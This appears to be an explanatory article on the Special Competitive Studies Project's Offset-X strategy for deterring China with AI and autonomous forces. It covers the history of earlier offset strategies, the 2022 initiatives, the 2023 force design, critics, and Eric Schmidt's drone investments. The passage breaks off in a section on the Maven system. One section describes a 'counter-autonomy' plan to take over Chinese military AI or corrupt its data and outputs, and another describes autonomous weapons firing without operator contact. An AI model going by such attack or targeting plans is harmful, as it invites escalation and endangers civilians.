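# Offset-X: the Special Competitive Studies Project's AI-based military strategy for deterring China

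## The offset strategies that came before, 1950s to 2021

Offset-X is a proposal for restoring the United States' military advantage over China through artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous systems, software and dispersed forces. It comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy organisation chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. SCSP set out the idea in October 2022, turned it into a design for the armed forces in May 2023 and revised it in September 2025.

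The name Offset-X refers to three earlier American "offset strategies". The Special Competitive Studies Project's *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense* (2022) says in a footnote that the US military pursued these from 1950 to 2017 "with great results". Part of Offset-X's appeal depends on that record, which is more mixed than the footnote suggests.

An offset strategy is a long-term plan to cancel an opponent's advantage, usually in numbers or geography, with a different kind of strength. For example, a country that faces 10,000 tanks can find a way to destroy them cheaply from far away instead of building 10,000 of its own. The purpose is usually to deter an attack, either by threatening retaliation (deterrence by punishment) or by convincing the attacker that the attack would fail (deterrence by denial). Robert Martinage, a former US Navy official, argued in Small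 Wars Journal's *The Third Offset Strategy in Historical Context* (2015) for relying more on denial, and added that a force able to deny an attacker victory can usually punish as well.

### Nuclear weapons against Soviet numbers

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times the conventional (non-nuclear) ground forces of the United States and its key allies in Western Europe, according to Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, from the US research organisation RAND. Robert Work, the official who later led the Third Offset, told Manea (2018), in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*, that President Dwight Eisenhower asked how large an army would deter an invasion and was told about 90 divisions, each with ten thousand soldiers or more. Eisenhower thought an army that large would cripple the economy,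 and the European allies would not make up the difference.

The administration's 1953 policy, the New Look, substituted nuclear weapons for soldiers. A smaller US force in Europe would have battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invading army, an approach now called deterrence by denial. Longer-range nuclear forces would threaten the Soviet Union itself with "massive retaliation", which is now called deterrence by punishment.

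The Army then tried to work out how to fight on an atomic battlefield. *Beyond the Third Offset* (Hasik, 2018) recounts that in 1956 it began replacing the three brigades of an infantry division with five smaller "battle groups", spread out to survive nuclear strikes, and removed a layer of command. This left commanders with more units than they could control with the radios of the day. The Army abandoned the design in the early 1960s, when President John F. Kennedy moved to a strategy with more options short of nuclear war.

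The nuclear strategy partly worked on its own terms. Jackson (2014), in *Superiority at any Price?*, grants that the nuclear lead let the United States shrink its army without sending large numbers of troops to Europe. But US planners knew the lead was a "wasting asset", because the Soviet Union was building the same weapons. The threat of annihilation was also hard to believe over anything less than national survival. Jackson gives the example of two crises over islands near Taiwan, in 1954–55 and 1958. Massive retaliation did not deter China from starting them, and China ended up holding the Dachen islands. Jackson also argues that American nuclear threats pushed China, and eventually North Korea, towards their own nuclear weapons.

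### Precision weapons, sensors and stealth

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons, so the threat to use them first had lost much of its force. NATO, the Western alliance, was still outnumbered by roughly three to one along the front in central Europe, on Martinage's figures. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 had also shown American officers that modern armoured combat could bring losses of up to half in tank units.

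Harold Brown, defence secretary from 1977, and William Perry, who ran research at the US defence department (the Pentagon), based their strategy on accuracy. Most shells and bombs in earlier wars had missed, and accuracy fell with distance, so armies compensated by using large numbers of them. A guided weapon can be about as accurate at the edge of its range as up close. Brown and Perry combined such weapons with stealth aircraft, which radar struggles to detect, and with airborne sensors that could see far behind the front.

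A battle network tied these together by linking the sensors, communications, commanders, weapons and supplies that a modern force uses to find and strike targets. Work illustrates the idea with the air defence of Britain in 1940. Radar and human spotters detected the German bombers, staff in underground command posts interpreted the reports and gave orders, fighters and guns fired on the bombers, and factories and rescued pilots replaced the losses. The network directed fighters to the enemy, but until guided weapons arrived, pilots had to fight within sight of their targets, firing unguided rounds.

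The Soviet plan for Europe was to attack in waves, with later waves pouring through any gap the first one opened. A Pentagon demonstration programme called Assault Breaker combined airborne sensors with guided anti-tank weapons to hit the later waves before they arrived. The Army's AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 and a matching NATO concept set out how forces would fight this way. Corps commanders would attack formations still 72 hours from the front, while division commanders attacked those 24 hours away and battalions fought the enemy directly ahead. If the plan worked, NATO could deter an invasion by denial, because it could stop one without firing a nuclear weapon.

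The Soviet Union did not invade, so the new weapons were never tested against it. Their first major test came in 1991 against Iraq, when a US-led coalition defeated what was then the world's fourth-largest army within six weeks and with few losses. These gains had taken most of 20 years and four presidencies to achieve, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Offset* points out, and the effort had rarely featured in speeches.

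### Robert Work's Third Offset

China and Russia studied the 1991 war closely. Over the next two decades, both built what US planners call anti-access/area denial (A2/AD): missiles, air defences and sensors meant to keep an opponent's forces out of a region or stop them moving freely within it. The United States usually spent months building up troops and supplies at bases near the enemy and attacked only when ready. According to Martinage, A2/AD put nearby bases, ports and surface ships within reach of precision missiles, made non-stealthy aircraft easier to shoot down, and meant satellites were no longer safe. The fear was that an opponent could seize land before the United States could respond.

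Work was a retired Marine artillery officer and former under secretary of the Navy. The label came from a January 2014 YouTube video in which Paul Kaminski, a leading figure in the development of stealth, described how the United States had twice offset Soviet strength. Work became deputy defence secretary that May, and Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the programme on 15 November.

The technology this time was AI and autonomy. Work wanted machine learning throughout the battle network, with information from it reaching individual squad leaders. The programme also included autonomous and very fast weapons able to withstand cyber and electronic attack. Two of its terms recur throughout SCSP's later writing: human-machine collaboration, in which people and software share mental work such as analysis and planning, and human-machine teaming, in which people and uncrewed systems carry out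 missions together. Ylli Bajraktari, then Work's aide and now SCSP's president, told Manea (2025) in *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* that the theory of victory was deterrence by denial, which meant showing that US forces could find and stop an aggressor before it reached its goal, even inside an A2/AD zone.

Doctrine developed more slowly than the technology, and there was no equivalent of AirLand Battle. Hasik complained that little effort had gone into doctrine or organisation, although officials insisted that the offset was about more than technology. One concept, Raid Breaker, would use guns firing hypersonic projectiles, among other things, to shoot down salvos of incoming missiles. This makes economic sense only if each defensive shot costs much less than the missile it stops, and Work conceded in 2018 that interceptors still cost far more.

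Inside the Pentagon, Work ran the effort through two committees, which Gentile and colleagues consider central to it. The Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel brought together 15 to 20 senior officials from the armed services, regional commands and intelligence agencies each quarter. Below it, the Breakfast Club, a group of colonels and civilians of similar rank, met twice a month at 8:30 in the morning. Bajraktari estimated that at the start a third of the club's members believed in the idea, a third were sceptical but wanted to learn more, and a third came because they were ordered to. The services were the hardest to win over because they feared that spending on new technology would mean fewer brigades, squadrons and ships.

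The spending was modest by Pentagon standards:

| Body or project | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Capabilities Office (2012) | Found new uses for existing weapons, such as turning an air-defence missile into a ship-killer; its budget reportedly grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016 | Permanent from 2016 |
| Defense Innovation Unit—Experimental | Gave technology firms contracts in about 60 days, including $1.5 million for small drones that map a room before Navy special forces enter | Permanent from 2018, without "Experimental" |
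| Project Maven (2017) | Used AI to sort drone video for operations against the Islamic State | Spread to other weapon and information systems, after staff protests at Google over its involvement |
| Joint space operations centre | Shared information between the military and intelligence agencies | Became the National Space Defense Center in 2017 |

None of these changed the balance with China. Raj Shah, who ran the innovation unit from 2016, told the RAND researchers that the drones mattered less than proof that the Pentagon could buy quickly from unfamiliar suppliers.

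The Third Offset lasted less than four years as a programme. Deputy Secretary Work left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the panel once, and it last met in mid-2018. The new defence secretary, James Mattis, saw the offset as a method for getting capabilities, not a strategy. Gentile and colleagues also say that committees built to get around the bureaucracy were less needed once Work's view of China and Russia as strategic competitors had been accepted. That view was close to heresy in Washington in 2014, but by January 2018 it was the core of the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main planning document.

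### "With great results"?

The first problem with SCSP's footnote is its lineage of offsets. Nobody in the Eisenhower years spoke of a First Offset. Brown did use the word "offset", 15 times in one annual report by Hasik's count, but Gentile and colleagues call the numbered labels ahistorical. Work's circle adopted the labels to argue for a third offset. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official who helped lead the panel, spoke of the "myth" of the first two offsets, which she thought useful because it gave people permission to think differently.

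Some doubt that the second offset was a technology strategy at all. Pietrucha (2019), then a serving Air Force colonel, points out in *Shapes, Part II* that the Army began rewriting its doctrine for Europe in 1973 and published the result in 1976, before the main deep-strike programmes began. On this account, realistic training, an all-volunteer force and junior leaders who could think for themselves mattered most, and technology played a supporting role. But the RAND history dates the Pentagon's research programme on precision weapons to the early 1970s, so the order of events is less clear. The point about training is still strong, and it weakens the usual reading of the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's army was badly trained and badly led.

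The second offset was never tested in battle against a Soviet army, so Gentile and colleagues conclude that the Third Offset's premise rested on a reading of history "that cannot be proven".

Defenders reply that a deterrent succeeds by not being used, and they have real evidence of its effect on Soviet planning. Work argues that Soviet commanders redesigned their invasion plan around the first offset, aiming to break through before NATO could use nuclear weapons. He also says that in 1979 they ran a war game in which NATO could strike the later waves with guided weapons, and the invasion failed. After Assault Breaker's successful demonstration in 1982–83, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet General Staff, declared in 1984 that such weapons could match the battlefield effects of small nuclear ones. Martinage adds that Soviet officers wrote about the problem in their journals,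 held exercises on it and spent money on countermeasures.

This is good evidence that the second offset worried the Soviets, as intended. It doesn't show that they would otherwise have attacked, and Work's further claim that the offset helped "in no small way" to end the Cold War is much harder to support.

"Great results" is too strong a description of the Third Offset. Gentile and colleagues find that the short-lived effort produced no set of capabilities that offset China's or Russia's, though they count it a success at changing how the Pentagon thought and at building ties with Silicon Valley. Even that verdict warrants some caution, because they relied heavily on interviews with participants, including Work and Bajraktari. Work himself told Manea that the effort was unlikely to bring a lasting advantage like the earlier two. Commercial firms drive progress in AI, and any competitor can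 buy or copy what they make. An advantage in AI is therefore also what Jackson called a "wasting asset", and it would probably erode faster than the earlier ones did.

### From Work's office to SCSP

People involved in the programme went on to work on AI policy after it ended. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on what AI would mean for defence. Schmidt chaired it, Work was vice-chair, and Bajraktari became executive director after serving as chief of staff to the national security adviser. The commission delivered its final report in 2021, and SCSP began work the same year with Schmidt as chair and Bajraktari as president.

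The credits of the 2022 Offset-X report include people who had worked on the Third Offset. Work sat on SCSP's board of advisers, and Greg Grant, who with Bajraktari had helped him draw up the Third Offset's plan of action in June 2014, was a special contributor. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who had run Project Maven (not the Shanahan who let the panel lapse), was a defence adviser.

They brought the Third Offset's main convictions with them: that China is the rival to plan against, that the decisive technology comes from commercial firms, and that pairing people with machines will give an advantage. Bajraktari acknowledged this influence in 2025, telling Manea that AI, autonomy and human-machine teaming were still the defining technologies and that an Offset-X should put them into service quickly and in large numbers.

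## October 2022: the ten initiatives and the first objections

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) published a summary of Offset-X on 12 September 2022 and the full version that October. It wanted the plan to shape the next National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. SCSP offered ten initiatives as a starting point and stressed that they were not a war plan. The Pentagon would still have to build prototypes, test them in war games and work out how to fight with them.

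The "X" replaces a number. SCSP avoided the name "Fourth Offset" because it considered the list incomplete and expected any advantage from it to be temporary. SCSP senior adviser Ylber Bajraktari (not Ylli Bajraktari, its president) told a press briefing on 26 October, the Project for Media and National Security's *Cyber Media Forum* (2022), that an offset was not a destination "that you reach and then you can relax".

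### How China plans to win

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have spent more than two decades studying how the United States fights. They concluded that US forces depend on their battle network and that its key junctions are weak points. Under its concept of system destruction warfare, the PLA would use missiles, jamming and cyberattacks to break the network's connections. A warship might survive such an attack undamaged but have no targets or orders and eventually run out of fuel.

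SCSP expected the PLA to open a war by attacking the sensors the US uses to find and track Chinese forces. The PLA would attack command links and supply lines at the same time or soon after. Pressure on the US economy and political system would add to the resulting paralysis, until American leaders doubted they could help their allies and gave in. The PLA's A2/AD missiles and air defences already gave it many of the means to do this.

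The PLA's longer-term aim is intelligentized warfare, its term for warfare built on AI, big data and autonomous systems. It hopes to overtake the United States by reaching this stage first. SCSP cites a 2022 article in the PLA's newspaper that lists seven shifts this would bring, including one from "big eats small" to "fast eats slow". The evidence on intelligentized warfare is weaker than on system destruction warfare. Justin Lynch, SCSP's senior director for defence, said at the October briefing that his team had not seen the PLA publish a clear operational concept based on these ideas.

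### What China would struggle to copy

SCSP assumed that China could reproduce American military technology, so it looked for traits that would still give the United States an edge if both sides had the same equipment. For example, if both armies use the same drone and the enemy jams it halfway through a mission, a sergeant used to making decisions can change the plan at once, while one who must ask permission may lose the chance.

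SCSP listed five such traits:

- experience of combat operations that combine several armed services
- junior leaders who can act on their own initiative
- long practice in supplying forces overseas
- a large network of allies
- an open society with a professional, apolitical military

It argued that the PLA was weaker in each of these areas. For example, PLA officers could win promotion through political loyalty, and China's only formal ally was North Korea.

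Offset-X relies mostly on deterrence by denial. If the PLA cannot paralyse US forces in the opening days of a war, its plan for victory fails and Chinese leaders have less reason to start one. SCSP also wanted to make a war more politically damaging for those leaders, which is closer to deterrence by punishment.

### Surviving the opening attack

The first initiative was to fight in small, connected units spread across the western Pacific, some of them inside the area the PLA expects to dominate. Each unit would have its own transport, sensors and weapons for destroying ships and aircraft. The units could combine their fire when connected, and a unit that lost contact could keep fighting by using AI tools to analyse its own intelligence. The PLA would therefore be unable to stop them all by destroying a single headquarters. Uncrewed systems would scout ahead and draw enemy fire. SCSP calls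 these systems "attritable", meaning cheap enough that losing many in combat is acceptable.

SCSP assumed that better communications and software had solved the control problem that caused the Army's battle groups to fail in the 1950s. Its main evidence was the first months of the war in Ukraine, where small, networked Ukrainian units had outmanoeuvred a more rigid Russian army. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the Ukrainians were defending their own country on land, while US units would be far from home, scattered across an ocean, and facing an enemy whose strategy centres on breaking the links between them.

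The resilience initiative deals with that danger by calling for backups for every part of the battle network, in space and on the ground. The PLA can block a message that relies on one satellite by disabling that satellite, but if the message can also go through hundreds of cheap satellites, a drone or a ship, the attack has to be much larger and is less certain to work. Better cybersecurity would protect the links, and "very large numbers" of cheap platforms would keep the network going during the first days. SCSP didn't say how many platforms this would take, so the cost is hard to judge.

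### Deciding and adapting faster

Human-machine collaboration and human-machine teaming came from the Third Offset. SCSP argues for both on the grounds that people are better at intuition, creative work and tasks that depend on context, while machines are better at precision, repetition and handling very large amounts of data. In collaboration, an officer could break a planning problem into parts, give the data-heavy ones to software and use the time saved to work out what the enemy intends. In teaming, a few operators could direct a swarm of uncrewed vehicles to overwhelm a defence or scout a street before soldiers enter it.

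This was the initiative with firm dates. SCSP wanted the first teaming capabilities in initial service by 2025. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was to have advanced collaboration tools ready by 2027. Both were to be part of daily operations at every level by 2030. The Joint Staff would write a common doctrine, which the Third Offset had lacked. The services could reinvest any money they saved this way, a sensible incentive since they had resisted the Third Offset.

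SCSP made no recommendation on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. It said only that military uses of new technology should comply with the laws of armed conflict. But it expected autonomous systems under human supervision to be essential as decision times shrank, and it wanted the Pentagon to explore how much autonomy to give them. SCSP left open what swarms should be allowed to do once jamming has cut them off from their operators, which is one of the hardest questions about them.

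The software initiative was about speed of adaptation. In the past, a lesson from the battlefield went up to headquarters, into doctrine and back down through retraining. An update can reach every drone of the same type as soon as programmers have written and sent it. To make this possible, SCSP proposed:

- cloud computing and shared stores of data
- military careers for programmers, data scientists and AI engineers
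- freedom for combat units to develop software for their own equipment
- faster security approval for new software, which SCSP called one of the worst bottlenecks

The last proposal carries a risk because the approval process keeps insecure software off networks that the PLA plans to attack. To address this, SCSP proposed building security in during development, as is commercial practice.

### Attacking China's own systems

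Three initiatives would use against China roughly the methods the PLA plans to use against the United States. One would disrupt the PLA's command and communications so that its units could not coordinate an attack.

Another initiative, counter-autonomy, targeted China's military AI. In the near term, the United States would look for ways to take over Chinese AI systems and use them as sensors deep inside China. In a war, it could corrupt the systems' data or outputs so that PLA troops stopped trusting them.

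Under the third initiative, if China tried to seize Taiwan, the United States would help Chinese citizens get around censorship, partly with AI-enabled messaging. SCSP hoped this would force the Chinese government to divert attention from the invasion to security at home.

### Preparing for a long war

System destruction warfare is meant to win quickly, but SCSP thought a war between great powers could last months or years. US commanders usually plan around the weapons already in stock, so they could run out of munitions before the war ended. SCSP wanted each war plan to come with an assessment of whether industry could replace what the plan would use up. It also wanted commanders to write alternative plans built around new technology.

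Allies would share a surveillance network with the United States. They would also join the Pentagon's effort, later called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all its services. SCSP accepted that this meant taking far greater risks with American secrets and technology. The remaining initiative was a partnership between government, industry, universities, investors and civil society, in response to China's policy of fusing civilian and military technology.

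### Are the advantages real?

James Holmes, who holds a chair in maritime strategy at the US Naval War College, reviewed Offset-X for the website 19FortyFive in December 2022. He wrote that offsets "aren't strategies in the classic sense", because a strategy works out how to use existing resources to reach a larger goal. SCSP had largely granted this by saying that Offset-X was not a war plan. It used the term "competitive strategy", which Holmes traces to Andrew Marshall, a Pentagon official who in the 1970s wanted to steer the rivalry with the Soviet Union towards areas of lasting American advantage. Ideally, competing there would also cost the Soviets far more. Offset-X likewise focuses on areas of lasting American advantage, but SCSP did not estimate costs for either side, so it is unproven that competing there would cost China far more.

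Holmes's other criticism is harder to answer. He argued that the effects of nuclear and precision weapons were fairly easy to predict, but that Offset-X also relies on political and social advantages. He agreed that these advantages exist but asked what "concrete military deliverable" openness would produce. The military value of junior leaders' initiative is easy to explain, since scattered units need people who can act alone. SCSP said much less about how an open society as a whole would help win a battle.

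China's weaknesses may also be smaller than SCSP suggested. The studies it cited on the PLA's corruption, rigid command and poor coordination dated from 2015 to 2019, and part of its case was an analogy with the Russian and Iraqi armies. SCSP acknowledged that the PLA had made better coordination a high priority. In September, SCSP wrote that the PLA "will necessarily" suffer a shortage of personnel, but in October it changed this to "will not necessarily". The first wording may have been a slip.

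The American advantages also had limits. US supply lines had not faced a serious attack since the Second World War, and SCSP warned that some allies might stay out of a war or refuse to let US forces operate from their territory. At the October briefing, the moderator pointed out that "there's no Poland next to Taiwan" to send help through. Lynch replied that allies brought legitimacy, extra forces, bases and more directions to attack from, and that China would need a long time to match this. The moderator said that China still had the stronger relationships around Taiwan, and the discussion moved on.

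The moderator also asked whether the United States could dominate AI as it had once dominated nuclear and precision weapons. Rivals can copy or buy commercial AI, a weakness Offset-X shares with the Third Offset. Lynch answered that dominance in AI would help Offset-X but was not required. In a later article for Breaking Defense, he and his colleague Jung-Ju Lee accepted most of the objection, writing that theft and open publication now spread technology so fast that "static capabilities" can no longer give a lasting advantage.

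SCSP's defence therefore rests on how each side uses the technology. In National Defense Magazine's *Emerging ‘Offset-X’ Strategy Addresses Chinese Threat* (2023), Mark Montgomery and Luke Vannurden, who had both worked on the October report, argued that China would struggle to match American performance even with the same equipment. This defence holds only if US forces adopt new technology at least as fast as the PLA does. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), which deals with deterring China in general and not with Offset-X, argues that the United States is losing the ability to field its technology quickly and in large numbers, partly because its procurement process is suited to peacetime. If this is right, the United States is weak in the ability that Offset-X most depends on.

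### The risk of escalation

SCSP described several ways a crisis could escalate. Countries may misunderstand or ignore each other's red lines in cyberspace and space. Better sensors and faster weapons make it tempting to strike first, and a country that is losing badly may consider using nuclear weapons. SCSP did not apply these warnings to its own proposals for attacking Chinese systems.

The censorship proposal is the clearest example. SCSP argued that China's government puts its own survival above national security and depends on controlling information. If so, Chinese leaders could reasonably see an effort to break that control during a war over Taiwan as an attempt to overthrow them. Attacks on command systems carry a different danger, since leaders who cannot reach their forces may be unable to restrain them or enforce a ceasefire.

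SCSP's best defence is that it proposed the censorship campaign for wartime, when deterrence would already have failed. That defence doesn't apply to counter-autonomy, because the United States would have to get into Chinese systems before a war began. If China discovered the intrusion, it might think the United States was preparing to attack, even if the United States intended only surveillance. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025), which is also about deterrence in general, notes that governments cannot see each other's intentions and warns that the logic of "peace through strength" can mislead.

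### Schmidt's investments

On 5 December 2022, Eric Schmidt and Work presented Offset-X to a wider audience in The Atlantic's *How to Stop the Next World War* (2022). Three days later, Responsible Statecraft's *AI weapons investors get an undisclosed advertorial in the Atlantic* (2022) criticised the magazine for not telling readers that both men could profit from the policies they recommended. Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, invested in military AI, and Work chaired the board of SparkCognition Government Systems, which sells AI for national security. The Atlantic did not respond to a request for comment.

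Schmidt had faced similar criticism over the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. A CNBC investigation, which Newsio reposted, found that he made several direct investments in AI start-ups while chairing it. CNBC found no sign that he had broken rules, and the commission was meant to include people from industry. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, still called the investments "absolutely a conflict of interest", though he said they were technically legal. The privacy group EPIC adds that the government withheld Schmidt's 38-page financial disclosure and that the Schmidts' fund pays for SCSP.

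The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, makes the different complaint that Schmidt pursued personal and business ties with China's AI industry while warning Washington about it. SCSP declined to comment on those findings.

Schmidt has since gone into the drone business. In January 2024 Gizmodo, citing Forbes, reported that he was building a start-up called White Stork to make attack drones for Ukraine, and remarked that he seemed to be capitalising on his own vision of AI in war. By July 2025 he was chief executive of another company, Swift Beat. It agreed to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones that year at cost, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025).

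A third company, Perennial Autonomy, which Schmidt launched as Project Eagle, sells to the US military. It makes the Merops, a small drone that shoots down other drones. The Army bought 13,000 of them early in the 2026 war with Iran, DefenseScoop reported, at about $15,000 each, or roughly $195 million in total. In May, Army Times' *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* (2026) reported the $500 million deal. That autumn the company was one of the two top scorers in the second phase of a Pentagon drone competition, according to Terrill's *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family* reported that the contracts at stake were worth $300 million.

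Schmidt therefore has a large financial interest in one of SCSP's main recommendations, buying cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers. This doesn't show that money shaped the 2022 report. His drone companies became publicly known only later, and their sales at cost suggest that profit is not his only motive. The recommendation may also be right, since the Merops costs less than the $30,000 to $50,000 Iranian-designed drones it shoots down, the reverse of the Third Offset's problem with interceptors. But readers need to know about such interests to judge the advice, and SCSP's October report lists its contributors without disclosing their investments.

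## May 2023 to mid-2025: the force design and what the Pentagon tried

In May 2023 SCSP turned Offset-X from a list of initiatives into a design for the armed forces. In *Offset-X*, Lynch, Lee and colleagues (2023) described what US forces should be able to do, which technology could help immediately, and how units, training and purchasing should change. They wanted to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan between 2025 and 2030, the years they thought most dangerous.

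Pentagon planning guidance calls for designing new forces 5 to 15 years ahead, so the United States would fight a war in 2027 mostly with forces it had already designed. Lynch and colleagues therefore separated actions that could help by 2027 from slower ones.

### Objectives, functions and characteristics

The design had five objectives:

- make a war cheaper for the United States and its allies, and costlier for China
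- make the PLA's existing weapons and plans less effective
- make US actions harder for the PLA to predict
- move risk from people to machines, and from expensive equipment to cheap equipment
- get US and allied forces into the region and keep them supplied under attack

The third objective depends on Lynch and colleagues' argument that PLA commanders work from detailed plans prepared in advance, with a branch for each likely turn of events. If American forces had more possible moves, they would have to prepare more branches and would be less confident of victory. This could make a cautious leader hesitate, but the wider range of moves could also make it harder for Chinese leaders to tell a defensive move from preparations for an attack.

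The report then worked through eight military functions, seven of them standard: command and control, intelligence, movement, fires (striking targets), sustainment (supply), information and protection. For each one, SCSP started with the mission, then identified the capability it required and technology that might provide it. For example, scattered units need supplies that the PLA cannot easily find. One answer was an uncrewed, semi-submersible boat, inspired by those that drug smugglers use, which could carry spare parts and some munitions but not bulk cargo.

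SCSP added adaptation as an eighth function because software lets both sides change their tactics quickly. Adaptation would require central experts to build and test software, people in combat units to spot problems and try out local versions, and others to update the networks.

The technologies in the report's annex varied widely in maturity. The JASSM-ER, a stealthy cruise missile with a range of about 1,000 km, was already in service. A proposal to make hydrogen fuel from aluminium and water was based partly on a car that students had built. SCSP admitted that listing such capabilities was much easier than working out how to build them. As in 2022, it gave no overall cost.

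Finally, SCSP listed nine characteristics of the future force. The table gives examples of the actions it attached to each.

| Characteristic | Action meant to help by 2027 | Slower action |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered units that decide locally | Form small joint units with their own transport, sensors and weapons | Train them to evade or take over PLA sensors |
| People and machines working as teams | Put software that helps with decisions into initial service by 2025 | Reorganise units in light of experiments |
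| Better software, updated faster | Let combat units write software and speed up security approval | Create military careers for programmers |
| Equipment built around software | Buy many low-cost drone aircraft to fly with crewed fighters | Build a virtual test range for military AI |
| Decisions based on data | Give units commercial analysis tools | Connect data across the Pentagon |
| Payloads before platforms | Standardise the connections between them | Develop payloads that fit any platform |
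| Information advantage | Use AI to get around Chinese censorship | Invest more in ways to attack military AI |
| Control of the radio spectrum | Carry out the Pentagon's 2020 spectrum strategy by 2025 | Use AI to map signals and deceive PLA sensors |
| Leaders who understand technology | Send generals and admirals on a one- to two-week course | Reserve some posts for officers with a technology qualification |

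A platform is a ship, aircraft or vehicle, and a payload is the sensor, weapon or jammer it carries. SCSP prioritized payloads over platforms because a new class of ship takes many years to build, while a new sensor can go on an existing ship.

### A landing on Taiwan, step by step

SCSP's proposals can be combined into a battle scenario, though SCSP did not write one out in full. In this scenario, Chinese landing ships set out for Taiwan. By then, the United States and its allies have stored weapons in containers and underwater, and small US units have spread out across allied territory.

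1. **Finding the fleet.** Large US surveillance aircraft would probably not survive the opening phase, so cheap jet-powered drones search for the ships, some of them launched from Taiwan. Small satellites add images. Software combines the reports, even if the drones belong to different services and cannot exchange data directly.
2. **Losing contact.** The PLA jams a unit's satellite link, and the unit's communications system automatically finds another route. In a mesh network every device can pass messages on, so the PLA has no single hub to destroy.
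3. **Deciding alone.** If those links fail too, the unit relies on its own sensors and AI tools, and may fire without asking headquarters. SCSP called this a "network-based" force, by which it meant local decision-making and not a permanent digital connection.
4. **Striking.** Decoys and cheap drones approach first, so that the fleet reveals its defences and uses up its missiles. Anti-ship weapons follow from several directions. Other isolated units do the same, and the damage adds up.
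5. **Fighting on land.** SCSP expected some Chinese troops to get ashore anyway. Groups of soldiers and drones attack them, especially in cities, where fighting consumes a lot of supplies. China has to send more ships across the strait, which creates more targets.
6. **Adapting.** When the PLA changes its jamming or camouflage, the unit uses data it has just collected to adjust its drones' software. In 2023 such a change typically took months or years.

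The third and fourth steps are the weakest. Two units that cannot communicate may fire at the same ship and leave another untouched, and neither would know if a ceasefire had begun.

They also raise the question SCSP left open in 2022 of what autonomous weapons may do once jamming has cut them off. The 2023 annex partly answered it by calling for systems that could target landing craft and warplanes "automatically" once certainty was high enough, within the rules of engagement. SCSP did not say how high, which is an important omission because the strait is full of merchant ships.

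### Replicator

In August 2023, three months after the report came out, Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, the Pentagon's most direct attempt to counter China with large numbers of cheap autonomous systems. The timing alone does not show that SCSP influenced it. Hicks wanted "multiple thousands" of attritable systems in service within 18 to 24 months.

By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones through Replicator. The exact number is classified, but current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) it was in the hundreds, and a Congressional Research Service review found the same, according to WTMA (2025). Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reported that T.S. Allen, the project's former director, had thought it was on track when he left a few months earlier.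 MeriTalk reported that thousands more drones were on contract, but Replicator still fell far short of its target, which was for drones in service.

Part of the trouble was the choice of equipment. Some systems were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon selected them, according to Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of US military spending. WJBC, summarising a newspaper investigation, also reported unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays.

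The most serious problem for Offset-X was software. Responsible Statecraft reported that the Pentagon had struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones. More money and factories can solve a shortage of drones, but without this software more drones would need more operators, and SCSP's design assumes that a few people can direct many machines at once.

The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that it had since moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within US Special Operations Command. Supporters argue that Replicator's real achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* partly supports this by describing a first order of 30,000 small attack drones for 2026, but it does not show that Replicator made that order possible.

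### Connecting the services

SCSP's design depends on something like CJADC2, the effort to link the sensors and commanders of all the services. That effort began in 2019, so it did not come from Offset-X. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the effort after six years. GAO staff interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region or speciality.

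CJADC2 is supposed to end what officials call "swivel chair" analysis, in which someone reads data from one system and types it into another. GAO found that the services were still pursuing their projects largely in isolation. The Pentagon had no framework to guide spending or measure progress, and people running experiments often did not know what others had learned. Excessive secrecy blocked data sharing, and officials knew of no one working on the problem. CJADC2's leaders told GAO that such problems were outside their authority.

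GAO warned that on this course the Pentagon would reach its goal slowly and inefficiently, "if at all". The Pentagon agreed with two of GAO's three recommendations and partly agreed with the third, and GAO listed all three as still open.

There was some progress below that level. Stars and Stripes (2025) pointed to the Joint Fires Network, a prototype from US Indo-Pacific Command that gives different services and allies a shared picture of targets. But a useful prototype in one command does not solve the problem GAO identified, which is that nobody is making such projects fit together.

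### Twenty people or two thousand?

The strongest evidence for human-machine collaboration comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the corps developed the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Third Offset's Project Maven. Probasco traces the system to Robert Work's team, not to Offset-X.

Maven combines data from satellites and other sensors, and its algorithms highlight possible targets in the images. An analyst checks them, a commander decides whether to strike, and the software passes the request to a unit that can fire, then stores the damage assessment. Soldiers tested Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which ended with live fire at practice targets. Developers produced a new version about every 90 days, and company engineers worked beside the soldiers.

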